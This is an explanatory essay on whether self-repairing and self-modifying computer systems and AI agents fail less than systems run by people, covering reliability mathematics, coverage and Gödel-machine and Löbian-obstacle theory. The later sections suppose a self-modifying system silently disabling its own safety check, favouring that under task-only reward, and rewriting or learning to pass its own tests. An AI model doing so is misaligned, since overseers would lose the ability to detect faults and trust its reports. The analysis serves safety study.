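# Do self-repairing and self-modifying systems fail less than systems run by people?

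## Self-repair, self-modification and the human operator

A self-repairing computer system detects and corrects its own faults, without waiting for a person, to restore its intended behaviour. A self-modifying system makes lasting changes to its own code, settings, memory or goals, and those changes may alter the intended behaviour itself. Both take over work from operators, the people who run, maintain and repair systems in service. Operators make mistakes, so systems that do this work themselves might fail less, but they might also fail in ways that no operator would have caused.

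A web server can hang when two parts of its program are each waiting for the other to finish. The program is still running, but it stops responding to requests. If an operator is on duty, an alarm goes off, and the operator logs in, investigates and restarts the program. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on clusters of machines, can restart the program without an operator. A small agent on each machine checks the program at intervals with a "liveness probe" and restarts it once the number of failed checks exceeds a set limit.

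The action is the same in both cases, but it can go wrong in different ways. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* recommends a liveness probe for this sort of deadlock, but warns that a badly designed one can cause cascading failures. A server under heavy load answers slowly and fails the check, and the restart removes it when users need it most. According to the same page, the remaining copies then have to take on its work. *Liveness Probes are Dangerous*, a practitioner's article that grew out of internal documentation at the retailer Zalando, describes a probe that depends on an outside database as the worst arrangement. A brief database problem then restarts every copy of the program, though nothing was wrong with any of them. A tired operator could easily restart the wrong server, but would need a script to restart all of them in the same minute.

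### Faults, errors and failures

The standard vocabulary comes from the engineering of dependable computers, and Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set it out in full in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect produces, and a failure is the wrong service that users see. In the hung server, the fault is a piece of carelessly written code. It can stay dormant for months, until two requests arrive in an order that triggers it. The program then gets stuck, which is the error, and the failure occurs when a customer gets no answer. Many errors never cause a failure, because a spare takes over from the broken part or the program overwrites the bad value before anything depends on it. The distinct ways a system can fail are called its failure modes, and they include giving no answer and giving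 a wrong answer on time.

Human mistakes enter this chain at several points. An operator who sets a parameter wrongly introduces an external fault, while a programmer's mistake creates a dormant fault inside the system. A mistake in a maintenance manual is also a dormant fault until somebody follows the instructions. Failures also pass between components. When a database fails, its failure is a fault for the web server that relies on it. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell concede in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (2001) that which link counts as the cause depends on the viewpoint. They define a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error, and use the concept to avoid tracing causes back indefinitely.

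That concession matters for any comparison of people with machines. When a faulty probe restarts every server, one investigator will record a failure of automation and another a mistake by whoever configured the probe. Both are right, so a count of "human error" depends on who classified the failures. A system can also do exactly what its specification requires and still fail because the specification described the wrong thing, and its owners may discover this only after the damage is done.

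### The control loop

Automatic repair runs as a repeated cycle. *Self Healing*, a glossary entry from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), defines it as a loop that compares the system's actual state with the state its operators wanted and acts on any difference. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) divides the cycle into four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that all draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system.

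For the hung server, monitoring means checking the probe and the logs. Analysis means working out whether the silence is due to a deadlock or only a long queue. Planning means choosing an action, such as a restart or a move to another machine. Execution carries it out, and the next round of monitoring shows whether it helped. An operator goes through the same four steps but can also use knowledge that nobody put into the store, such as the fact that the database team had planned work for that night.

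Kephart and Chess, both at IBM, illustrate the loop with an accounting system that upgrades itself by installing five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of module dependencies to trace the problem to a single module, and sends a report to a software developer. Even in this optimistic example, a person repairs the fault after the system restores service.

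Detection, isolation and recovery can each go wrong. A system can raise a false alarm or miss a failure, and even a correct alarm can lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *A Survey of Self-Healing Systems Frameworks*, Schneider, Barker and Dobson consider recovery harder than detection, on which it also depends. Engineers use the term "coverage" for the probability that a system, once a fault has occurred, will detect it, isolate it and recover.

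Whether this counts as self-repair depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Kubernetes is outside the program it restarts but part of the cluster. Avižienis and colleagues say that maintenance, unlike fault tolerance, requires an outside agent, but they also observe that a system and its repairers together form a larger system that tolerates its own faults. By that reasoning, a server with an operator is also self-repairing, and the comparison is between software and people as repairers.

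### A scale of automatic change

One can rank automatic changes by depth on a five-step scale, from a restart to a change in the system's own rules.

Among automatic repairs, a restart changes the least. It discards the program's current state, including any errors, and returns the program to its starting state, which Fox noted in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002) is typically well understood and heavily tested. The underlying fault remains, and the developers of Kubernetes tell users to deal with it separately. Restarting often works because most of the faults left in large programs become active only under a rare combination of conditions, which has usually passed by the time the program is running again. There is little to reverse afterward, apart from the loss of any work held in memory.

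Failover moves the work to a spare machine. Unlike a restart, it works when a machine is dead, and the work can move back once that machine is repaired. But until then the system has one fewer spare, and if failovers cause no visible disruption, the system's owners may not notice that spares are running out until none remain. Identical spares also run the same code, so an input that crashes one can crash the other. Engineers call this common-cause failure and guard against it with a spare that has a separate design.

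Reconfiguration changes a system's settings, which lets it adapt to conditions as well as recover from them. It can also do harm in many more ways, because settings interact. Kephart and Chess warned that tuning one large subsystem can have unexpected effects on the whole system, and that components which keep adapting to one another may never reach a stable state. An old setting is easy to restore if the system kept a record of it, but the old condition may be harder to recover because neighbouring systems have adjusted in the meantime.

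A code patch can remove the fault itself. In the 2003 version, the system matches its diagnosis against known patches, installs the right one and tests again. If no patch exists, it alerts a programmer. The typical danger is a regression, in which a change breaks something that worked before. Engineers guard against regressions by repeating their tests after every fix, but the tests cover only what someone thought to test. Restoring the old code is simple, but it leaves in place any data the new code wrote.

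At the top of the scale, the system changes its own repair rules or goals. In its 2001 manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, IBM expected human experts to write the first healing rules and later systems to discover new ones. The most developed examples are now AI agents, which are language models that take actions with tools over many steps. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) writes the change as a function, f(Π, τ, r) = Π′. Here Π is the whole agent, made up of the model, its instructions and memory, its tools, and the structure that connects them. When the agent attempts a task, τ is the record of its actions, r is the feedback, and Π′ is the new agent that takes on the next task. To count as self-evolving, the agent must change because of its own experience, the change must persist and affect later behaviour, and the agent must have some means of exploring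 or learning on its own initiative.

In this scheme, the designer tries to choose f to maximise total utility over a series of tasks. Utility includes robustness only if someone adds it to the measure. If the measure rewards only finished tasks, a change that finishes more tasks but drops a safety check counts as an improvement. Changes are hardest to reverse at this step, because a change may have altered the part of the system that would have recognised the need to reverse it.

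Repair becomes self-modification as the changes go deeper. A restart or failover restores a state that people had already specified. A lasting change to settings or code may be meant as a repair, but it also modifies the system, which then differs from the one its operators approved even if the standard for correct operation is the same. Once the system's rules or goals change, that standard changes too, and "repaired" no longer has a fixed meaning.

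### From duplicate calculations to AI agents

The oldest recorded remedy for computing errors was to have people repeat the work. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that independent computers, who were then human clerks, do the same sum, preferably by different methods. The first electronic computers, from the late 1940s, had such unreliable parts that engineers applied the same idea to circuits, using duplicate units that checked each other and triplicate units that voted. Avižienis and colleagues date the concept of the fault-tolerant system to 1967, when Avižienis combined this masking of faults with detection, diagnosis and recovery. By 2003, IBM's zSeries servers, which came out of this tradition, had a mean time to failure of several decades.

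Those figures came from single machines in controlled surroundings. IBM's manifesto, by its research director Paul Horn, was about everything around such machines. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, and Horn argued that complexity was growing faster than the number and ability of administrators. By some estimates, supporting a billion connected people would take over 200 million technical staff. Even with enough staff, systems would need decisions faster than any human could make them. IBM's model was the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort, and its precedent was automatic telephone switching, which had spared AT&T from needing an impossible number of switchboard operators. Horn admitted that making life simpler for administrators would require more complex systems. His argument implies that the work must be automated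 if people cannot keep up, but not that the automated system will fail less.

A group at Berkeley and Stanford started from a gloomier premise. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, held that failures of hardware, software and people are all inevitable, and that scale makes even rare ones routine. A memory fault that struck about 1% of Google's machines in a year sounds negligible, but with some 8,000 machines it meant more than one a week. Their programme, recovery-oriented computing, therefore put its effort into repair. The usual formula for availability, the fraction of time a system is working, is

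A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. Only the ratio of the two matters, so halving the recovery time does as much good as doubling the time between failures.

"Crash-only" software treats every problem as a crash, so its builders have only one recovery path to perfect. Partial restarts cut recovery time by a factor of three to four in the control software of an amateur satellite ground station. According to *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, a summary of the project that Patterson and Fox led from 2001 to 2006, fast recovery also makes a fallible detector useful, because a needless restart then does little harm. To support human operators, the project's researchers built an undo function for the administrators of a mail server and proposed fire drills in which staff practise repairs on the live system.

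Schneider and colleagues reviewed the decade after IBM's manifesto, found no system that had achieved full autonomy, and assumed that some problems would always need a person. Gao and colleagues similarly described self-evolving agents' evolution without human intervention as an aspiration and not yet the norm.

### Two expectations

The first argument for automation is that machines do not tire, forget or mistype as people do. Brown and Patterson argued that even highly trained operators make mistakes, and that people tend to ignore warnings that do not fit their understanding of the system. In several of the field studies they cite, about half of all failures were attributed to operators. Patterson and Fox added that people are too slow to meet some availability targets. An availability of 99.999% allows about five minutes of downtime a year, which no system can meet if a person has to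 take part in every decision.

The opposite expectation is that automation moves human error from operators to designers and adds interactions that nobody foresaw. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued the first point in 1983. Brown and Patterson took the second from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose "normal accidents" occur when small failures combine in hidden ways with one another and with the recovery systems meant to contain them. Brown and Patterson also worried that recovery code is hard to test, so much of it goes into service untested or full of bugs.

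The two views are compatible. Kephart and Chess held both, predicting that autonomic systems would greatly reduce human errors but greatly magnify the consequences of any error people made in setting goals. They expected such errors to be very difficult to trace, because a policy acts on the system only indirectly, and they noted that an attacker who tampered with a policy could magnify its effects in the same way. The disagreement is therefore about how much harm each kind of error does. An operator's slip usually happens once, in one place, while a designer's mistake that gets through review and testing takes effect wherever the system runs, every time the conditions recur. Automation reduces harm overall only if the slips it prevents would have done more damage than the design mistakes it introduces.

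### What a fair comparison needs

Measuring those quantities requires giving people and machines the same tasks, which seldom happens in practice. IBM pictured a service provider with over 95% of its administration automated and only the exceptional problems left to staff. Even excellent operators would fail at a high rate there, because they would get only the exceptional problems. Scoring can also favor the machine. Schneider and colleagues count a system as successfully self-healing if it diagnoses a problem it cannot fix and passes it to an administrator. That is reasonable if the comparison also tracks what happens after the handover.

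Calculating a failure rate requires counting successes as well as failures, but nobody writes an incident report when an automatic restart works or when an operator notices a bad setting and corrects it. A collection of failures can show that a failure mode exists and may explain its mechanism, but it cannot show how often it occurs.

A comparison of failures has to consider severity as well as frequency. Fox gives the example of eBay, which had a single 280-minute outage in April 2002. A six-minute outage every week would have produced nearly the same availability over a year, about 99.94% against 99.95%, but hardly anyone outside the company would have noticed. Automation that prevents fifty short outages but causes one very long one can leave availability unchanged and users worse off.

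The comparison needs a realistic human baseline, which means engineers who have the monitoring tools, undo functions and practice that a well-run organisation would give them. Investigators must also trace causes equally far back for both sides. If they trace an operator's mistake to a confusing screen, they should trace a mistaken automatic restart to whoever wrote the health check that triggered it.

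Evidence about how quickly a system recovers is far easier to gather than evidence about the rare failures that do the most damage. Disk makers in 2002 quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which, as Fox remarked, only the very largest customers could hope to verify. Recovery times ran to hours or days, so anyone could check them.

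## What reliability mathematics predicts

Some failures are too rare to count, so engineers have to calculate their rates. By the late 1970s NASA expected a computer that flew an airliner to need a failure probability of at most one in a billion over ten hours. In *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, Bavuso (1979) considered it impractical to demonstrate such a figure by running computers until they failed, and looked to analysis and simulation instead. The results of these methods depend on the assumptions behind them. The formulas include the probability that a repair succeeds but not who carries it out, so they apply equally to a human operator and a program.

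### Coverage and the harmful spare

A spare is useful only if the system detects the failure and switches over, so its value depends on coverage, the probability that this happens. Bavuso traces the concept to work by Roth and colleagues in 1967, and the textbook chapter *Imperfect Fault Coverage* dates wide recognition of the problem to 1969. Arnold (1973) showed in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model* that a few single faults that defeat the duplication can severely shorten the average time to failure of a duplicated system, which is meant to fail only when two faults coincide.

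Suppose that n units run side by side and any one of them can do the whole job. Each fails during a mission with probability q, and the system recovers from a failure with probability c, the coverage. A unit can keep working (probability 1 − q), fail harmlessly because the system isolates it (qc), or fail without the system handling it (q(1 − c)). If one unhandled failure brings everything down, the system can survive only when no unit has one, which has probability (1 − q(1 − c))^n. That figure still includes the case in which all n units fail harmlessly and none is left to do the work, with probability (qc)^n. Subtracting it gives the reliability,

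R = (1 − q(1 − c))^n − (qc)^n.

The following values are illustrative, with q = 0.05 and c = 0.99.

| Units | Reliability | Chance of failure | Chance of failure if coverage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9500 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 0.9966 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 0.9984 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 4 | 0.9980 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 160,000 |

The fourth unit makes the system less reliable. It is needed only if the other three have all failed harmlessly, which happens in about 12 missions out of 100,000. But in 50 out of 100,000 it has an unhandled failure, which can take down three healthy units. At this failure rate, a fourth unit improves reliability only if coverage exceeds about 99.8%.

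Improving recovery can therefore prevent more failures than adding hardware, which is the mathematical case for automating recovery. In an invented example, an operator recovers from 90% of failures and a program from 99%. Two such units would fail in 1.2% of missions under the operator and 0.35% under the program. The advantage would reverse if the operator recovered from a larger share of failures than the program.

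*Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008) compares two ways of recovering and finds that the best number of units is two when each unit has its own coverage, as in the formula above, and four when the units vote. Both results hold over a wide range of realistic coverage values, provided that the units are fairly reliable. The example in the table peaks at three because its units are not very reliable, each failing in one mission out of twenty. With q at 1%, the formula gives 0.999702 for two units and 0.999699 for three, so adding a third slightly lowers reliability.

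Voting has a different optimum because its coverage depends on how many units are left. *Efficient Reliability Assessment of Redundant Systems Subject to Imperfect Fault Coverage* (Myers and Rauzy, 2008) explains that a majority can identify the first units to fail, but that the system has much more trouble choosing between the last two, since neither has a majority when they disagree.

Wu, in *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, took coverage values from tests for the units that connect an aircraft's computers to its control surfaces. Voting handled 99.2% of failures when four units were working and 99% when three were. Comparing the last two handled 89%, and a single unit monitoring itself handled 75%. Wu then proved that, for highly reliable units, the chance of system failure is approximately

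nλT(1 − c),

where λ is the failure rate of one unit, T is the length of the mission and c is the coverage of the first failure. Four units that each fail once in 10,000 hours have about a 3.2 in a million chance of bringing down the system in an hour. The chance of all four failing independently in that hour is one in ten thousand trillion, so nearly all the risk comes from a single failure that the system handles badly.

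The approximation also explains a surprising result in Wu's case study, where cutting the units from four to three slightly raised reliability. The product n(1 − c) is 0.032 for four units and 0.030 for three. A fourth vote improves recovery a little, but it also means a third more units that can fail. Four units is therefore generally the best number for voting systems, but some coverage values favor a different number.

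These results depend heavily on the assumption that an unhandled failure is fatal. *Software Tool Combining Fault Masking with User-Defined Recovery Strategies* (2014) models a different arrangement, in which three units vote and a spare stands by. The three voters have a reliability of 3R² − 2R³, where R is the reliability of one, since the group works when at least two are right. The spare adds (6C − 3C²)[R(1 − R)]², where C is its coverage. With R at 0.95, three voters alone reach 0.9928, and the spare raises that to 0.9978 at 50% coverage and 0.9995 at perfect coverage. Even at zero coverage the spare does no harm, because it never switches in. Redundancy has an optimum only where a botched recovery can damage working parts, as when a restart takes a healthy server out of service rather than simply having no effect.

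Bavuso describes a model of an aircraft computer with ten processors in which adding two memory modules increased the calculated probability of failure. The increase arose because the modellers had counted any second fault during a recovery as fatal, and more modules meant more chances of a second fault. The real machine could survive many such double faults, so Bavuso expected a more realistic model to show a benefit from the extra hardware.

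Wu's model also treats a failed unit as lost for the rest of the mission, which suits a flight but not a service that runs for years. The course notes *N-Modular Redundancy* derive the mean life of three voting units without repair as 5/(6λ), where λ is each unit's failure rate. That is shorter than the 1/λ of a single unit. Voting still makes the system more likely to survive a short mission, but once each unit's chance of having survived drops below one half, a single unit is more likely to be working than the voting system. A long-lived system therefore needs a person or a mechanism to replace its failed parts.

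### Coverage outside the laboratory

In the second part of the same study, Wu treats coverage as a quantity that changes while the system diagnoses a fault, not as a fixed property of the recovery mechanism. More time generally allows a better diagnosis and higher coverage, until the system must act or lose the chance to recover. In Kubernetes, the number of failed probes required before a restart is one setting that balances longer diagnosis against acting in time. An operator usually takes longer than a program, which may raise coverage if the system can wait minutes but reduce it to zero if it can wait only seconds.

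Dugan and Trivedi (1989) found in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* that treating every detected error as temporary can make a system less reliable.

Coverage also depends on which faults occur and what users ask of the system. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses a program whose output is examined by a separate checker. It shows that a change in the program's faults, or in the requests it receives, could in principle move the checker's coverage anywhere between 0 and 1. Engineers often estimate coverage by injecting faults. Popov and Strigini accept this for cosmic-ray damage, where a stronger radiation beam can produce more of the same kinds of fault, but they see no general reason why injected software bugs should resemble real ones.

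Averaging can mislead even when every measurement is correct. In an invented example, 1% of requests are hard. The program fails on 10% of those and on 0.1% of the rest. The checker catches half the failures on hard requests and 99% of the failures on easy ones. Its coverage appears to be 98.5% when averaged over all requests, but it catches only 74% of failures, because about half of them come from the hard requests. An operator's record has the same weakness if it comes mostly from routine incidents.

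### Repairs that introduce faults

A repair can also remove one fault and leave another. Take a simple illustrative model in which each attempt removes a fault with probability s and, independently, adds one with probability b. Let E be the average number of attempts needed to clear one fault along with any new ones that the repairs create. The first attempt leaves 1 − s + b faults on average, and each of those needs E attempts in turn, so E = 1 + (1 − s + b)E. If s is larger than b, this gives

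E = 1/(s − b).

A repairer with s = 0.9 and b = 0.2 needs about 1.4 attempts on average. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.4, it needs ten and introduces four new faults. The success rate falls by less than half, but the number of attempts grows sevenfold because the difference between s and b shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1.

If s and b are both 0.5, a repairer that keeps trying will eventually clear every fault, but the average number of attempts is infinite. If b is larger than s, the number of faults tends to grow. With s = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the number has a one in three chance of never returning to zero. When b is larger than s, it is better to leave the fault alone or give it to a better repairer. An operator with the same two probabilities would do the same damage per attempt, but an automatic loop can make hundreds of attempts before anyone checks whether faults are increasing.

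The published models make different simplifications. Brown and Proschan, in *Imperfect repair* (1983), let each repair make a device as good as new with probability p, and otherwise only as good as it was just before it failed. This describes many restarts well but leaves out repairs that make things worse. Most software reliability models were even more optimistic. According to Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi, these models assumed that programmers fix every fault immediately and add no new ones, which the three considered impractical. Under that assumption, the number of faults can only fall, which mathematicians call a death process. Kremer (1983), in *Birth-Death and Bug Counting*, generalised this to a birth-death process, in which repairs can also create faults and the rates can change with time. The s and b model is a much simpler model of this kind, with constant rates.

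The rates are probably not constant, because repairers tend to fix the easy faults first, after which s falls. The values have to come from tests of actual repair tools. The model also treats all faults as equal. Popov and Strigini note that a programmer can fix a bug whose effects the checker always caught and introduce one that the checker misses. The program alone may then fail less often while the whole system fails more often. A repair tool that measures success by the number of alarms would record this change as a success.

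### A hundred changes in a row

Small risks add up when a system keeps changing itself. If each change has a 1% chance of introducing an undetected fault, and the changes are independent, the chance of having no such faults after 100 changes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It drops below 50% at the 69th change. A check that catches nine out of ten of these faults cuts the risk per change to 0.1% and raises the chance of having none after 100 changes to about 90%.

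That improvement lasts only as long as the check does. Suppose the system can also alter the check, and disables it at the fiftieth change without anyone noticing. The chance of no undetected fault after 100 changes is then 58%. If every change instead has a 1% chance of silently disabling the check, the chance is 68%. After 500 changes, it is 3% with a check that can be disabled in this way, compared with 61% with a permanent one. In the long run, the system accumulates faults almost as fast as if it had never had a check. These illustrative figures treat damage to the check as accidental, but a system rewarded only for finished tasks may favour it. Measuring how strong that tendency is in practice requires experiments with self-changing agents.

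Testing later changes more strictly can limit the total risk of accepting a bad one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a fixed limit on a self-modifying system's total chance of error and divides it among the proposed changes. Suppose the limit is 5% and change number k is allowed an error chance of 5%/(k(k + 1)). The first change may have a 2.5% chance of being wrongly accepted, and the hundredth about five in a million. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many changes follow, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%.

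Under this method, later changes need far more evidence, so the system will miss some real improvements. The guarantee covers only the measure the designers chose, and it requires each test to remain valid given everything that has happened before. A system that can rewrite its tests, or learn what passes them, may break that condition. The team's short demonstration showed that such a system can adopt changes, but not that its error rate stays within the budget over a long series of changes.

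The arithmetic of compounding also assumes that every step carries the same risk. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for AI agents, whose long tasks are comparable to long series of changes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord explored a model with a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. By 2026 Ord had changed position and concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

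*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the usual curve of success against task length cannot establish that an agent's hazard declines during a task. If each task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The combined curve then flattens, as it would if agents became safer with time. Repeating the same tasks can help separate the two explanations. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. Zhao applied a version of this test to data from METR, which measures what AI models can do. For five leading models in one data release, the results suggested that the hazard rises within a task. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long people take on each task. Zhao cautions that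 the same pattern could appear if human time is only a loose measure of a task's difficulty.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of long agent runs, also reports an accelerating hazard and advises operators to plan for less than the constant-rate estimate. The evidence leans toward rising risk, but it does not justify replacing the constant-rate law with a fixed law of rising risk. For a self-modifying system, the 37% figure is best treated as a baseline; the true figure would be lower if each change made the next one riskier, and higher if the system found and removed its earlier faults.

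Self-repair often fails because the system doesn't find an earlier fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The first fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the wrong state. One cannot calculate coverage from these figures, because the sample left out runs in which an agent recovered and succeeded. Restoring an agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In many of the others, the fault lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

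### One mistake in many places

The reliability table assumed that the units fail independently. If they don't, the benefit of spares can almost disappear. Popov and Strigini report that both experiments and theory have refuted the intuition that separately written programs fail independently. Some requests are hard for every programmer to handle, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

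Differences in difficulty between requests can make two programs fail together much more often, even if their failures are independent on any given request. Suppose two separately written programs each fail on 1% of requests. If every request is equally hard, both fail on one request in 10,000. If the failures all fall within a hard 2% of requests, where each program fails half the time, each still fails on 1% overall, but both fail on one request in 200, which is fifty times as often.

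Voting among programs gives little protection against mistakes they share. McAllister, Sun and Vouk stress in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* that agreement is different from correctness. If the only possible answers are "restart" and "do not restart", two wrong programs must agree, and they outvote a third that is right. Copies of a single program give even less protection, because they share every fault.

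The same reasoning applies to the people or software that maintain a fleet of machines. Suppose that 100 servers each have their own operator, who has a 1% chance per month of wrongly shutting the server down. If the mistakes are independent, an average of one server goes down per month, and the chance of losing more than ten in a month is less than one in ten million. Now suppose that the operators are replaced with identical software that also has a 1% chance per month of making the mistake, but makes it on every server at once. The average is still one server per month, but all 100 go down together about once every 100 months.

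If the service can run with 90 servers, its users will almost never notice the operators' mistakes, but the software will cause a complete outage about once every eight years. Software ten times as reliable would cause one about every 80 years, still far more often than the independent operators would. But if the servers cannot cover for one another, every lost server hurts some users, and the same improvement cuts the average harm to a tenth.

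The example understates how often operators make the same mistakes, because real operators share manuals, training and confusing screens, and often run the same script on many machines. They probably still vary more than identical copies of a program do, because people work at different times and notice different things, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. The example also overstates the risk from the software, because its owners can apply a change to a few servers first and stop if something goes wrong. This gives the software some of the variety that separate operators have, if the fault appears before the change reaches the remaining servers.

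## Proofs about machines that rewrite their own decision rules

In the calculations above, every change carried some risk, and the risks accumulated. A system that changed itself only after proving that the change was beneficial might avoid this. Computer scientists have designed such a system on paper, and logicians have found limits on which changes it could approve.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be quite poor, a proof searcher that runs alongside it, and a utility function u, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The designer writes u into a list of axioms, together with descriptions of the hardware, the initial code, the computing resources each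 operation uses and whatever is known about the environment.

The searcher works through small programs that generate proofs. Each one can propose new code for the machine and builds its proof from the axioms using only valid steps. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a statement of the form

u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep the present code at time t).

The machine then checks that there is still time to act, waits until t has passed and runs the new code. It only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

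The machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite has higher expected utility than keeping the present code. If it kept the present code, it would go on searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the proof must include that possibility. Any rewrite the machine makes is therefore better in expectation than waiting for an alternative, which is Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. The proof must also account for the rewrite's effect on all later ones. A rewrite can still turn out badly, because the guarantee covers only expected utility.

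The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it is useful in practice only if they are also true. If the hardware axioms leave out memory faults, the proofs apply only to a chip that never has them, and no such chip exists. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests a version in which theorems hold only with some probability. The environment can be partly unknown if the axioms correctly describe the range of possibilities.

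The utility function is taken as given, and the machine can replace it only if the replacement is provably better by the old function's standard. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The utility function would rate this as an improvement, but the machine could never correct the change afterward.

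The machine also has to pass up good rewrites if it can't prove they are useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these may be about useful changes. Other useful changes may have proofs that take too long to find. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs according to probabilities that can fall exponentially with program length. In an illustrative language of 16 instructions, a program of 20 instructions would get about one part in 10²⁴ of the time. The machine can speed up its searcher later, but it has to find the first rewrite at the original speed.

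### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

Approving a rewrite means trusting the decisions the rewritten machine will make. Löb's theorem limits how far a proof can establish that trust. Under the theorem, a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof in this system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Since 0 = 1 is false, the statement "if 0 = 1 has a proof in the system, then 0 = 1" means that no such proof exists, and so that the system is consistent. If the system could prove this statement, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

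Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor is useful partly for working out things the agent hasn't. It needs a general proof that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem blocks such a proof, because the agent can establish the claim for a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe. So the agent can't use such a proof to approve even an exact copy of itself.

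Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analysed this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013 in work on tiling agents, whose properties repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also held that a realistic result must let an agent trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict.

The agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms if the agent's own axioms include the assumption that the weaker ones are sound. But that successor can approve only a successor with still weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

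Carelessly relaxing the proof requirement can cause a different failure, in which an agent puts off an important task forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed this in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Each version of the agent leaves the task undone because it concludes that a later version will do it, and every later version reasons the same way.

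### Probability and testing instead of proof

The main reply is that an agent doesn't need certainty about its successor. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. His observation removed the obstacle but did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors.

Demski and colleagues sketch such results for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they would face. The proof is short if the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Any plan that involves self-modification then has an equivalent plan without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. However, this agent makes every decision at the start, so it has no later decisions to trust.

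An agent that decides one case at a time can fail to coordinate with its own later decisions. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, it expects $4 on average from red and $2 from green. It may therefore choose red, although green both times would pay twice as much as red both times. An agent with this problem has a reason to rewrite itself to plan both choices together.

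The theorem for this kind of agent needs strong assumptions to exclude such cases. A self-modification must change the agent's response to only one situation and must not force further modifications. The agent must know its own decision rule, and its best choice in one situation must remain best when it plans two situations together. It must also value its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and regard the assumption as a weakness. Even under these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so it might still do so when indifferent.

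Testing is another substitute for proof. Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked on a "success-story algorithm" that undid each self-modification unless measurements showed that the system had received reward faster since making it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system of AI agents, uses benchmark tests instead of proofs. Testing makes self-modification practical, but the evidence covers only what has happened so far. As Demski and colleagues point out, an agent cannot fully learn the value of a permanent change to itself, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

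### Which agents keep their goals

Even an agent that perfectly predicts the effects of a rewrite has to decide which goals to judge them by. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change either their policy, the rule that selects their actions, or their utility function. An agent's total value is u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ and so on, where each u is the utility of one step, between 0 and 1, and γ is below 1 and gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 10.

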